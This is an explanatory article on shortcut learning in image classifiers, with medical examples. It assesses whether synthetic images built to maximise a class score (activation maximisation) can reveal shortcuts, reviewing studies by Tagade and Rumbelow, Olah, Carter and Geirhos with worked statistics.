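# Detecting shortcut learning before deployment with synthetic inputs that maximise a model's output

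## Shortcut learning and inputs built to maximise a model's output

Shortcut learning occurs when a machine-learning model comes to rely on a feature that predicts the right answer in its training data but has no proper connection to what the model is supposed to detect. Such a feature is called a *shortcut*, or spurious cue. Models that rely on shortcuts can do very well in testing and then fail in use, so developers, particularly of medical software, would like to find shortcuts before deployment. One proposed method needs no test images. A program searches for the input that the model scores highest for some class, such as "tumour", and a person inspects the result. If the slide image produced for "tumour" contained a pen mark, that would be a reason to hold the model back.

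The models discussed here are *classifiers*, which assign each input, in this case an image, to one of a fixed list of classes. A classifier computes a number for each class, called the *class score* or logit. The softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of the results, so scores of 2 for tumour and 0 for benign become 88% and 12%. Most current image classifiers are deep neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the outputs of the layer below and passes it through a non-linear function. A network often has millions of weights, which a training program adjusts a little at a time to reduce the model's errors on a *training set* of images with known labels.

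Developers then measure accuracy on a *held-out test set*, which consists of labelled images not used in training. Usually they gather one collection and split it at random into training and test images. This detects a model that has merely memorised its training images, but not one that relies on a shortcut, because a random split puts the same cues into both parts in roughly the same proportions.

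### What test accuracy misses

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) illustrate the problem with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but did no better than guessing once the objects moved, because it had learned location. A rule based on shape would also have passed the first test, as would a rule that counts white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Testing on pictures of the same kind cannot distinguish these rules. Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts as decision rules that succeed on test data from the same source as the training data but fail on data that differ systematically.

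The same thing can happen with biopsies. Suppose a hospital supplies equal numbers of tumour and benign slides, and its laboratory has left a mark on 95% of the tumour slides and 5% of the benign ones. A model that relies on the mark alone gets 95% of each group right, so it scores 95% on held-out slides from that hospital. A second model relies on cell shape and scores 90%. Anyone choosing by test accuracy picks the first. At another hospital, where marks have nothing to do with the diagnosis, the cell-shape model still scores 90% and the mark model scores 50%, no better than a coin. (It scores 50% however common the marks are there, so long as they are equally common on tumour and benign slides.)

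Collecting more slides at the first hospital would not change the mark model's score, which would be 95% on a thousand slides or a hundred thousand. Training does not push the model towards cell shape either, because a model that already uses the mark would gain no accuracy there by using cell shape as well. If each cue gives a yes or no and the two err independently, the most accurate rule for that hospital follows the mark whenever they disagree, since the mark is right 19 times for every error and cell shape only 9 times.

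Documented cases in medicine look much like this:

- Chest X-rays can carry a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the picture, and a network can use it to work out which hospital took the image, as Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, found.
- Surgical ink beside harmless moles cut the share that a skin-cancer classifier correctly cleared from 84.1% to 45.8%, according to *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), which photographed the same 130 lesions with and without the ink.
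- Chest drains, which doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung, appear in many of the X-rays that are supposed to teach a model to detect one, a hazard that *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) still treats as current.

The skin-cancer classifier already had approval as a medical device in Europe.

Zech and colleagues also measured how much a test set can overstate a model's performance. They trained a pneumonia detector on X-rays pooled from two institutions, Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% of the images showed pneumonia, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The detector scored 0.931 on held-out images from the same two institutions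 and 0.815 on images from Indiana University. Ranking patients by hospital alone, without using the X-rays, would have scored 0.861 on the pooled test set. Within each hospital, where knowing the hospital doesn't help, the detector scored only 0.805 and 0.733, so much of its 0.931 on the pooled set came from telling the hospitals apart.

Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the outside figure is imprecise, and hospitals differ in many ways besides their tokens. Zech and colleagues strengthened the case with a further experiment, using training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each institution, that differed only in each institution's share of the pneumonia cases. When the two had equal pneumonia rates, the detector scored 0.739 on held-out images from the training sites and 0.732 at Indiana. When the shortcut was strengthened by setting the rates to 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the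 NIH, the score rose to 0.899 on the training sites and fell to 0.641 at Indiana.

Which feature identified the hospital is less certain than later accounts suggest. Geirhos and colleagues write that the pneumonia model itself recognised the hospitals, for example by the token. Zech and colleagues had trained a separate network to identify the source of each image. It was correct for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images, and it did not need the token, because most regions of the image were enough on their own to identify the hospital. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, again found that reliance on a shortcut varied with how strongly it was correlated with the label in the training data.

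The natural way to catch shortcuts is to test the model on images from other hospitals, if the developer can get them. But this exposes only the shortcuts that fail at those hospitals. Patients with a treated collapsed lung have chest drains in every hospital, so a model that detects drains could pass an outside test and still miss untreated patients in the emergency department, who need the diagnosis most. This is a reason to examine the model itself as well as its test results.

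### Searching for the highest-scoring input

*Activation maximisation* is a search for the input that makes a chosen unit or class score as high as possible. For images it also goes by the name of feature visualisation. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, trace it to work by Dumitru Erhan, Yoshua Bengio and others in 2009. For a class score, the problem is

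x* = argmax over x of [class score(x) − penalty(x)]

where x ranges over all possible images, "argmax" means the x at which the bracket is largest, and the penalty is a number that grows as the image becomes less like a natural one. The result, x*, is a *synthetic class image*.

No program can try every image, so the search starts from random noise and improves it step by step. At each step it computes the gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in each pixel on the bracketed expression, and moves all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises it. The model's weights stay fixed throughout, whereas training uses the same calculation to adjust the weights on fixed images. *Prototype Generation* (Tagade and Rumbelow, 2023) gives a typical recipe for making a synthetic class image, which it calls a prototype. The recipe starts with a random colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and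 adjusts it until the model assigns every class about the same probability. It then takes 512 gradient steps to raise the chosen class score. The penalty is for large differences between neighbouring pixels, and random shifts, rotations and changes of scale during the search discourage patterns that raise the score only in one exact position.

A synthetic image can be built to maximise either the class score or the class probability. Nguyen and colleagues report that several earlier groups got better pictures from raw scores. But an image that maximises the raw score for "hartebeest" is likely to raise the score for "impala" too, since the two antelopes look alike. With only two classes, tumour and benign, the diagnosis depends entirely on the difference between the scores, so a feature that raises both equally could fill the synthetic image without affecting the diagnosis. The logarithm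 of the probability takes the competing classes into account, and Nguyen and colleagues favour it on theoretical grounds.

### A case where the method must work

Let an input consist of just two numbers, the strength of the tumour-like cell shape and the strength of the laboratory's mark, and let the model be linear:

score = 1·shape + 3·mark

Without some limit on the input, the score has no maximum, because doubling both numbers doubles the score. We therefore fix the length of the input at 1, meaning that shape² + mark² = 1. The best input then points in the same direction as the weights, (1, 3). Dividing the weights by their length, √10 or about 3.16, gives (0.32, 0.95). The mark supplies nine tenths of the score, 2.85 out of 3.16. Instead of fixing the length, we could subtract a penalty of 1.58 times the squared length from the score, which leads to the same input.

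Here the synthetic input accurately represents the model. The gradient is (1, 3) everywhere, so every starting point leads to the same synthetic input, whose components are in the same ratio as the weights. Someone who had never seen a slide from the hospital could use this input to see how much the model depends on the mark.

There is no such guarantee for a deep network. Its gradient changes from one image to the next, and gradient ascent stops at whatever local maximum it reaches. Many high-scoring points are not recognisable pictures. When Nguyen and colleagues maximised the "bell pepper" score of CaffeNet, an early image classifier, without any penalty, they got fine-grained noise that the network classified as a bell pepper.

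Even a perfect search can mislead. Change the two-cue model so that the mark stops counting once its strength passes 0.2, a ceiling that two ordinary network units can produce:

score = 1·shape + 3·(mark or 0.2, whichever is smaller)

The best input of length 1 is now (0.98, 0.2), which is nearly all cell shape. Suppose that on real slides the shape value runs from 0 to 0.3, and the mark is either absent or present at strength 0.2. A mark then adds 0.6 to the score and cell shape adds at most 0.3, so every marked slide outscores every unmarked one. The model depends on the mark for every real slide, but its highest-scoring input hardly shows the mark, because that input's shape value is far higher than any real slide's.

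To keep the search closer to real images, researchers add a *prior*, which is any constraint or image generator that favours realistic pictures. The smoothness penalty above is a weak prior, and a generator network that can only produce natural-looking images is a strong one. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that with a strong prior, it is unclear whether a feature in the picture came from the classifier or from the prior. They also note that searches from different random starts often converge on similar images, although several distinct kinds of image may score highly for a class. The searches could therefore miss a shortcut that appears only in the other kinds.

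### Global and local questions

A *heatmap*, the more familiar tool for inspecting a classifier, marks which parts of a given image influenced the model's output. The simplest heatmaps display a gradient over the unchanged image, while activation maximisation follows the same gradient to produce a new image. Tagade and Rumbelow distinguish the local question of what mattered in one image from the global question of what the model responds to for a class over all possible inputs.

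Local explanations can be enough to reveal a shortcut. In the study of skin markings, gradient heatmaps pointed to the ink, but someone had to have an inked image and think to check it. In the biopsy example, a heatmap of an unmarked slide has no mark to highlight. A heatmap also shows which region affected the output but not which feature of that region mattered. A bright patch over a group of cells may reflect their shape or the colour of the stain, which can be part of a *site signature*, the traces of stain, scanner and preparation that reveal which laboratory an image came from. Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues (2026), in *ProDG*, complain that heatmaps leave users to guess at the reasoning behind the highlighted region. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, object that most analysts read heatmaps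 one image at a time and assume that the cue is visible to people. The second objection applies equally to synthetic images, which also need someone to recognise what is in them.

Nguyen and colleagues give an example where it helps to examine what a model has learned about a whole class. They trained CaffeNet on photographs whose colour channels they had swapped, as a software bug might do. The synthetic images for each class came out in the wrong colours. Accuracy scores and heatmaps could easily miss this fault, because the swap affects every image alike and leaves everything in the image in the same place.

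Activation maximisation can be *data-free*, meaning that it needs the trained model but none of its training or test images. This is useful where privacy rules keep patient images inside the hospital, and Tagade and Rumbelow argue that it also lets the method find failures that no test set contains. The term refers only to the classifier's own data. Borycki and colleagues describe their method as data-free, although it creates its pictures with FLUX, a general-purpose image generator with its own training data.

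Researchers take five positions on how much a synthetic class image can establish about a model. Tagade and Rumbelow hold that people who inspect these images can discover a model's shortcuts before any test image exposes them. Critics reply that a network may process synthetic images quite differently from real ones, and so the synthetic images may misrepresent how it classifies real images. Others would repair the method by adding knowledge of real images to the synthesis, usually through a generator. Some would search collections of real images for the cues that drive the model's scores, instead of synthesising images. Others trust only tests that separate the cue from the diagnosis, such as the *insertion test*, which adds a suspected cue to images that lack it and counts how many predictions change to the suspected class.

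## The case for inspecting synthetic class images

Supporters of synthetic class images argue that a test set can reveal only the failures that occur in it. In the documentation for its interpretability software, Leap Labs, the company Jessica Rumbelow runs, gives the example of biopsy slides, where a developer could find laboratory markings in the synthetic image for cancer without having any slide on which the model fails. Rumbelow had applied deep learning to digital pathology at the University of St Andrews, according to MATS's profile *Jessica Rumbelow*.

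The case for inspecting synthetic class images is strongest when the shortcut never fails in the available data. Suppose a hospital's laboratory marks 95% of tumour slides and 5% of benign ones. On 1,000 held-out slides, half of them tumours, a model that relies on the mark misses 25 unmarked tumours and wrongly flags 25 marked benign slides. Sorting those 50 errors by whether the slide had a mark would reveal the shortcut, but someone would have to think of marks first. If the laboratory instead marks every tumour slide and no benign slide, the model makes no errors, and no slide from that hospital can separate the mark from the diagnosis. The mark still raises the model's tumour score, so a search that follows the gradient can still put a mark in the synthetic image.

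*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) argues for a related advantage of synthesising images over looking through real ones, which is that synthesis separates the causes of a model's behaviour from things that merely accompany them. Nguyen and colleagues use the example of a unit that responds strongly to a photograph of a bird on a branch. The photograph alone doesn't reveal whether the unit responds to the bird or to the branch. A search that starts from noise should add a branch only if a branch raises the unit's output. In a tumour classifier, a developer wants to know what causes a high tumour score, which may be mainly a laboratory mark that has nothing to do with why the patient has a tumour.

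Tagade and Rumbelow argue that synthetic class images are a useful complement to test accuracy but no "magic bullet". Critics object that nobody can guarantee the images are trustworthy. Tagade and Rumbelow reply that test accuracy carries no guarantee either, since two models can agree on every test image and differ on the next one. They also make a more ambitious claim, that developers can use the images to verify that a model has learned sensible features and will therefore perform reliably in use.

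The modest claim requires only that shortcuts sometimes appear in the pictures. For a clean picture to be evidence against a shortcut, as the ambitious claim holds, a shortcut would almost always have to appear if the model had one. The model whose response to the mark stops growing at a strength of 0.2 is a counterexample, because its highest-scoring input barely contains the mark, even though its predictions on real images depend on it. Nearly all the evidence that supporters offer consists of shortcuts that somebody found, which supports only the modest claim.

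### Early finds

Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015), in *Inceptionism*, a post on Google's research blog, described synthesis as a way to check whether a network had learned the right features. They wrote that a fork needs a handle and two to four tines, while its size, colour and orientation do not matter, and that a synthetic image of a fork can help to show whether the network has learned this distinction. One of their networks failed this check for "dumbbell" because its synthetic images showed dumbbells with muscular arms attached. Mordvintsev and colleagues guessed that the network had never been trained on a dumbbell without an arm holding it.

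This is what supporters hope for, because people noticed a cue that accompanies dumbbells in photographs, the arm, without having any photograph that the network got wrong. But the post reports no test on real photographs, and the pictures alone don't show how much the arm matters. Suppose a dumbbell adds 5 to the class score, an arm adds 2, and the network answers "dumbbell" whenever the total passes 4. It would then recognise every dumbbell without an arm and never mistake a bare arm for a dumbbell, yet the highest-scoring image would still include an arm, because the arm raises the score. If the dumbbell added only 3, the network would miss every dumbbell without an arm, but the synthetic image could look much the same.

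In two of the cases that Nguyen and colleagues describe, the researchers also tested their findings on real data. In the first, they searched for images that would make an image captioner, a model that describes a picture in a sentence, output "A bird is sitting on a branch". They got branches and trees without any birds. When they edited the bird out of a real photograph of a bird on a branch, which the model had captioned correctly, the new caption still mentioned a bird. In the second case, they synthesised videos for each class of a network that classifies short videos by activity. The results looked like sets of unrelated frames, which suggested that the network ignored the order of events. When the researchers shuffled the frames of real videos, the network's top answer stayed much the same.

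In both cases the synthetic input raised a suspicion, and an edit to real data confirmed it. One edited photograph doesn't show how often the captioner reports absent birds. Shuffling frames is a more general test because researchers can apply it to every video in a collection. Nguyen and colleagues made these images with a generator they had trained on ordinary photographs, so the findings also depend on a stronger prior than the one Mordvintsev and colleagues used.

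Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) ran the most thorough of the early tests in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*. They studied InceptionV1, a network trained to sort photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection, into 1,000 classes. They ran a million of these photographs through the network and, for each one, recorded the responses of all the units in a layer at one random position. After that, they laid out the records on a flat map with similar records close together, divided the map into cells, and synthesised a small picture for the average record in each cell. The result is an *activation atlas*, which they could also restrict to the records that raise the score of a single class.

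The atlas for "great white shark" included something that looked like a baseball, apparently because one combination of units responded both to the red stitching on baseballs and to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. If so, adding a baseball to a picture of another sea animal should push the network towards "great white shark". Pasting a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale did change the network's top answer to "great white shark", and a larger baseball changed it to "baseball".

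Carter and colleagues then tried ten such patches, suggested by the atlas for various pairs of classes, on 1,000 photographs from the class in question. The patches changed the model's answer to the predicted class in about two in five photographs, and in about half when the researchers could choose the best corner and size. They also tested patches of random noise to check whether a patch worked merely by covering the original object.

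This is much better evidence than the dumbbells, because a prediction made from synthetic pictures held up across many real photographs. But it comes from hand-picked cases in one network. Carter and colleagues write that not every pair of classes yields such a patch and that a more systematic search would probably work better. An atlas also requires a large sample of real images, so a hospital would need biopsy slides to make one for a biopsy model. A sample of 100,000 images was often enough, but an atlas can display only responses that occur in its sample.

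It is also debatable whether the baseball is a shortcut. Carter (2019) calls it one in a blog post announcing the work under the same title. But baseballs do not accompany sharks in photographs, so a baseball does not predict "great white shark" in the training data. The most striking picture seems instead to have led to a different fault, a detector too coarse to tell teeth from stitching. This fault does not increase training error because no training photograph combines a whale with a baseball. Carter and colleagues found a cue that better fits the definition of a shortcut when they compared "wok" with "frying pan". Something like noodles appeared on the wok side, and they suspected that the training photographs had more noodles in woks than in frying pans. However, pasting noodles onto a frying pan had a weaker effect on the output than the baseball did.

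### Why the search needs constraints

All of these pictures depended on constraints. Without constraints, the search produces patterns that score highly but are unrecognisable, like the "bell pepper" noise described earlier.

Gradient ascent usually makes small, scattered changes instead of drawing a pepper, partly because an image has so many pixels. A colour image 224 pixels square consists of 150,528 numbers. Suppose that each number runs from 0 to 1, and that changing any one of them by 0.01 in the right direction adds only 0.0002 to the class score. If the effects add up, changing all of them raises the score by 30, which is enough to make the class almost certain, and a person might not notice any difference. A deep network is not linear, so the effects add up only approximately. Drawing a pepper would mean changing thousands of neighbouring pixels by large amounts in a coordinated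 way, which usually raises the score more slowly, and gradient ascent follows the fastest increase.

The structure of the network adds to the problem. Many image networks slide a small filter across the picture two pixels at a time. If the filter is three pixels wide, it covers every second pixel in a row twice and the pixels in between only once. The gradient therefore tends to be larger at alternate pixels, and following it produces a checkerboard pattern in the image. Olah and colleagues think this accounts for an important part of the noise, but say they do not fully understand why the noise forms.

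Olah and colleagues sort the remedies by how strongly each one constrains the search. The mildest is to penalise large differences between neighbouring pixels, or to blur the image a little at every step. Both suppress the noise, but they also suppress genuine edges. Another remedy is to shift, rotate or rescale the image at random before each step. Patterns that depend on exact alignment with the network's filters lose their effect when they move by a few pixels, so only patterns that survive the movement, such as the shape of a pepper, accumulate. The strongest remedy is to use an image generator, but a feature may then come from the generator's prior. Weak constraints avoid these misleading correlations, but Olah and colleagues warn that the resulting images have less connection to how the model behaves on real pictures.

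Olah and colleagues' own method also changes the search so that it adjusts the strengths of colour waves instead of pixels. Any image can be built by adding up such waves, from broad ones that span the picture to fine ones that alternate from pixel to pixel. The researchers scaled the waves so that fine detail had no advantage over broad shapes. They also corrected for the way colours vary together, using correlations measured in the training set, so even this fairly weak prior contained a little information from real images. The pictures improved and formed faster, but the researchers could not tell whether the change merely sped up the search or steered it towards different images.

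A synthetic image can mislead even when it is recognisable. An image that Olah and colleagues generated for one unit in a network showed eyes and downward curves, so a viewer might infer that the unit detected the tops of dogs' heads. They then generated several images at once, with an added term that rewarded differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had upward curves. The unit turned out to respond mostly to the texture of fur. Real photographs broadly confirmed this, and one that activated the unit showed a spoon with a similar colour and texture. Someone who checks for shortcuts with a single synthetic class image could likewise mistake one typical arrangement of a feature for the feature itself.

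### The 2023 procedure

Tagade and Rumbelow wanted synthetic images that the model would process much as it processes real ones. They kept the random movements of the earlier method but made them far larger. They also went back to adjusting pixels directly, because they found that searching over waves gave images unrepresentative of the natural class. Their method starts from random pixel values between 0 and 1. The first stage reduces the variance of the class probabilities until they are nearly equal, at about 0.1% each for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. In the second stage, each of the 512 steps begins by rescaling, rotating and shifting the image at random. The program then computes the gradient of a loss that combines the negative of the class score with the penalty on differences between adjacent pixels, and changes every pixel in the direction that reduces the loss.

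The adjustments use Adam, a standard optimisation algorithm that sets each pixel's step size from the recent history of its gradient. Tagade and Rumbelow used a learning rate of 0.05. Adam's steps are typically about as large as the learning rate, so a pixel that keeps moving in one direction could cross the whole range from 0 to 1 in about 20 steps. At that rate, 512 steps are plenty to replace the starting noise.

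| Setting | Olah and colleagues | Tagade and Rumbelow |
|---|---|---|
| What the search adjusts | Strengths of colour waves | Pixels |
| Starting image | Random noise | Random noise, balanced across classes |
| Steps of Adam, at rate 0.05 | 2,560 | 512 |
| Random change of scale | Up to 5% | Up to 30% |
| Random rotation | Up to 5 degrees | Up to 180 degrees |
| Random shift | Up to 16 pixels, then up to 8 more | Up to half the image in each direction |
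| Penalty on differences between adjacent pixels | None | Yes |

Tagade and Rumbelow chose the large movements by testing 125 combinations of scaling, rotation and shifting on one class, "goldfish", in ResNet-18. They kept the combination whose synthetic image had the highest path similarity to 100 real goldfish photographs. Path similarity measures how closely two inputs agree, layer by layer, in the units they activate. The procedure therefore runs without data, but real images helped to choose its settings. The choice was also close: the best five combinations scored between 0.560 and 0.564, and three of them rotated the image by at most 30 degrees instead of 180.

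The size of these movements matters a good deal for finding shortcuts, because they favour features that raise the score wherever they appear and whichever way up they are. This suits a goldfish, but the network that told stars from moons had learned only their position in the picture, and random shifts of up to half the image would tend to hide that shortcut. A metal token that always sits at the edge of a chest X-ray could fade for the same reason, if the model responds to it only there. In its documentation, Leap Labs advises users to switch the movements off when the position of a feature matters, as in brain scans, and calls the option very experimental. A user therefore has to know something about the likely shortcut before choosing the settings that could reveal it.

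The penalty on adjacent pixels has a similar drawback. It discourages fine texture, including both noise and real cues such as the sharpness of a particular scanner. The user sets its weight. Leap Labs compares this to focusing binoculars and suggests starting at zero and increasing the weight gradually, with a lower weight for blurry images and a higher one for noisy ones. This is reasonable advice for getting a clear picture, but it leaves a person to decide when the picture looks right. A developer who expects to see cells might stop adjusting once cells appear. Leap Labs had itself warned, in its launch statement, against methods that people tweak until the result looks sensible.

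### The academic gown and the mortarboard

Tagade and Rumbelow tested whether people could learn anything from the images by making predictions from them and checking those predictions on photographs. They used a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet and two of its classes, "academic gown" and "mortarboard" (the square cap that graduates wear). Neither class is among the 11 they had drawn at random to measure path similarity, and they do not explain why they chose these two.

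The synthetic image for "academic gown" prominently showed a light-skinned face, so Tagade and Rumbelow predicted that the network would recognise gowns more often on lighter-skinned people than on darker-skinned people. They collected 50 photographs of each group from the internet, trying to keep the quality, setting and size comparable. The network was right for 72.5% of the lighter-skinned wearers and 60% of the darker-skinned wearers. The average probability it gave to "academic gown" was 0.62 for the lighter-skinned group and 0.54 for the darker-skinned group.

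This result is weaker than it looks. With 50 photographs in each group, the standard error of the difference, which measures how much the gap would vary from one random sample to another, is

√(0.725 × 0.275 / 50 + 0.60 × 0.40 / 50) ≈ 0.094

or 9.4 percentage points. The observed gap of 12.5 points is about 1.3 standard errors. If the network were equally accurate on both groups, a gap at least this large in one direction or the other would turn up by chance about 18% of the time (p ≈ 0.18). The data are compatible with anything from a 31-point advantage for lighter-skinned wearers to a 6-point advantage for darker-skinned wearers.

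The percentages do not fit the stated sample size either. Accuracy on 50 photographs has to be a multiple of 2%, so it cannot be 72.5%. Both figures would fit groups of 40, with 29 and 24 correct. The gap would then be about 1.2 standard errors, with p about 0.23. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of this size at the usual 5% threshold, Tagade and Rumbelow would have needed about 220 photographs in each group.

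The network may still treat the two groups unequally. Tagade and Rumbelow report that lighter-skinned people are over-represented in the ImageNet training photographs. Carter and colleagues had noticed that the people in their atlas of InceptionV1 had a uniform skin colour, which they also suspected reflected the training data. The synthetic image may well reflect a real feature of the data, but it shows which face raises the score most, not how far the score falls for a different face. A network could score the lightest face highest and still recognise gowns just as reliably on everyone. Only tests on the photographs could show whether accuracy differs between the groups, and there were too few photographs to tell.

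The prediction about mortarboards did better. Tagade and Rumbelow saw that the face was much fainter in the synthetic image for "mortarboard" than in the one for "academic gown". They inferred that a face counts towards "academic gown", and predicted that the network would tend to mistake a mortarboard for a gown when the picture also contained a face. They tested this on photographs of mortarboards with and without faces, and made sure that the ones with faces contained no gowns.

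| Photographs | Correctly recognised | Average probability of "mortarboard" | Average probability of "academic gown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortarboard without a face | 92.3% | 0.77 | 0.05 |
| Mortarboard with a face | 70.5% | 0.67 | 0.25 |

The gap in accuracy is 21.8 points, and the average probability of "academic gown" rose fivefold, as predicted. The combined probability of all classes other than these two fell from 0.18 to 0.08, whereas a face that merely distracted the network would have spread the lost probability over many classes.

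Tagade and Rumbelow do not give the number of photographs, so it is hard to tell how firm the result is. With 50 in each group, the gap in accuracy would be about 2.9 standard errors, which chance would rarely produce. But 12 correct out of 13 is also 92.3%, and with a group that small the gap could easily be luck. More photographs would not remove a second problem, which is that the two groups probably differ in more than faces. A mortarboard without a face is probably lying on a table or standing alone in a product photograph, while one with a face is on somebody's head, usually smaller in the frame and at a different angle, with hair and shoulders around it. Any of these differences could lower the accuracy. Carter and colleagues avoided this problem by adding a baseball to a photograph and changing nothing else. Adding faces to photographs of mortarboards, or masking the faces already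 there, would have tested the prediction about faces more directly.

The case study still shows that people can use synthetic images to make a specific, checkable prediction without first seeing the model make a mistake. The prediction about mortarboards specified the cue, the class that would suffer and the class that would gain, and the photographs confirmed all three. A developer with only a test accuracy for "mortarboard" would have had no reason to sort the photographs by whether they contained a face. The useful clue came from comparing the images of two similar classes, because the face in the gown image was not suspicious by itself, since people wear gowns. A pathologist checking a biopsy model would likewise do well to compare the tumour image with the benign one.

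Tagade and Rumbelow's results do not show how often this method works. They report two predictions, both correct in direction, which would happen by chance a quarter of the time if each direction were equally likely. They do not report how many other images they looked at, how many of those suggested nothing, or whether ResNet-18 had shortcuts that its synthetic images did not reveal. They made the predictions without data, but they needed photographs to test them.

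*ML Interpretability*, a video sponsored by Leap Labs, gives an example closer to the biopsy case. The presenter works through a Leap Labs tutorial about a classifier that sorts photographs into "tank" and "no tank". The classifier gave a photograph of a tank a 98% probability of being "tank". The synthetic image for "tank" was grey and cloudy and had no tank in it, while the one for "no tank" had green lines like grass. The presenter guessed that the tanks in the training photographs had stood under cloudy skies. A heatmap of the original photograph was consistent with this guess, as it marked the sky and the background but not the tank. After further training on more varied photographs, the heatmap marked the tank. Leap Labs chose this example and paid for the video, so it illustrates the method but does not test it. It is also an easy case, because the synthetic image for "tank" contained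 no tank at all. A biopsy model that used both cell shape and a laboratory mark would produce an image that is harder to interpret, with plausible cells and perhaps a faint mark among them.

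## The case that synthetic images misrepresent how real images are classified

Inferring a shortcut from a synthetic class image assumes that the network processes this odd image much as it processes real ones. If it doesn't, a laboratory mark in the synthetic image for "tumour" might play no part in the diagnosis of real slides, and a model that regularly relies on such marks might produce a synthetic image without them. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) argue in *Don't trust your eyes* that the assumption does not hold for synthetic images made in the usual way.

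Robert Geirhos co-wrote both the newer paper and the 2020 paper on shortcut learning that used the stars and moons example. The newer paper circulated from 2023 and appeared the next year at ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences. It includes an experiment on ordinary networks and a proof about how much a highest-scoring input can reveal. It also shows that a developer could alter a model so that its synthetic images mislead an auditor while its predictions on real images hardly change. Tagade and Rumbelow acknowledge this problem and leave it open.

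### Path similarity

Two photographs of cats should activate many of the same units in a network, since both show paws, and a good synthetic image of a cat should activate those units too. To test this, Geirhos and colleagues ran images through InceptionV1 and, for each pair of images, computed Spearman's rank correlation between the two sets of unit outputs at each layer. This measure replaces each output with its rank, so it depends only on the order of the outputs and not on their size. It is 1 if the units rank in the same order for both images, about 0 if the two orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For example, if a layer's five units output 8, 5, 3, 1 and 0 for one photograph and 50, 60, 20, 10 and 0 for another, the orders differ only in the top two units, and the correlation is 0.9.

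A raw correlation means little by itself, because any two images have something in common. The researchers therefore rescaled it:

path similarity = (synthetic − different) / (same − different)

Here "synthetic" is the average correlation between synthetic images and photographs of their class, "same" is the average for two photographs of one class, and "different" is the average for photographs of two different classes. If these are 0.35, 0.50 and 0.30 in some layer, the path similarity there is (0.35 − 0.30) / (0.50 − 0.30), or 0.25. A value of 1 means that synthetic images correlate with photographs of their class as strongly, on average, as those photographs correlate with one another.

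The researchers estimated that comparing photographs from all 1,000 ImageNet classes would have taken about 1,800 years of computing, since the network's largest layer alone produces 802,816 numbers per image. They instead drew ten classes at random, made ten synthetic images for each with the method of Olah and colleagues, and excluded photographs that the network misclassified. Path similarity between synthetic and real images of the same class was close to zero through roughly the first two thirds of the layers. There, a synthetic cat resembled real cats, in the units it activated, about as much as a photograph of an aeroplane or a pizza would. Similarity rose in the last third. Two other correlation measures showed the same pattern.

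The rise in agreement at the last layers is only weak reassurance. The search raises the class score, and those layers feed directly into it, so some agreement there is almost bound to appear whatever happened earlier. The mismatch in the first few layers matters little for the method, because those layers respond to features such as edges and colours, and Geirhos and colleagues accept that a synthetic image may differ from a photograph in such details. Their criticism concerns the middle layers, where Olah and colleagues had reported units that respond to parts of objects.

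One of the paper's reviewers asked whether the synthetic images scored badly only because the network was unfamiliar with them. The researchers recomputed the two reference values with photographs from ImageNet-V2, a newer collection of the same classes on which standard models lose 10 to 15% of their accuracy, and from NINCO, a collection of objects outside the 1,000 classes. Except in the last few layers, photographs of one class in these collections still agreed with each other much more than synthetic images agreed with ImageNet photographs. Ordinary unfamiliarity is therefore an unlikely explanation, but a more extreme kind remains possible. The check also compared unfamiliar photographs only with each other, and they may be unfamiliar in the same way. A closer test would have compared ImageNet-V2 photographs with original ImageNet photographs of the same class.

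A high path similarity would be of little help to someone looking for shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds only to grass, in a network trained on photographs where every cow stands on grass. If the unit's synthetic image showed a realistic cow on grass, the image would pass the test, and the viewer would wrongly conclude that the unit detects cows. A low score also doesn't make a synthetic image worthless. Carter and colleagues used a related kind of synthesis to find that a baseball made this same network mistake a whale for a shark.

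### Silent units

A typical unit in a network outputs zero whenever its weighted sum is negative, and some units may output zero for every training image. Geirhos and colleagues call these units *silent*. Deleting them would not change the network's prediction for any training image. Activation maximisation may still find inputs that activate them, because synthetic images usually produce much stronger responses than photographs do. If the synthetic image for a silent unit showed fur, a viewer would naturally conclude that the network uses the unit to detect fur.

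A class score is never silent in this sense, so the problem affects synthetic class images only indirectly. A search for a high tumour score can activate silent units along the way. A feature that raises the score through these units would appear in the image even though it did not influence the classification of any training slide. How often this happens would depend on how many silent units the network has and how strongly they are connected to the class score. A unit that is silent on one hospital's slides may also respond to slides from another hospital, in which case the odd feature in the synthetic image would be a useful warning.

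### What the highest-scoring input leaves open

Better searches and cleaner pictures might fix the problems above, but Geirhos and colleagues prove a limit that would remain even if the search were perfect. In their proof, each input is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, such as pixel values, and its score also lies between 0 and 1. The viewer is given the exact inputs with the highest and lowest scores, along with both scores, which is more than a synthetic class image provides. The viewer must use this information to predict the score of any other input.

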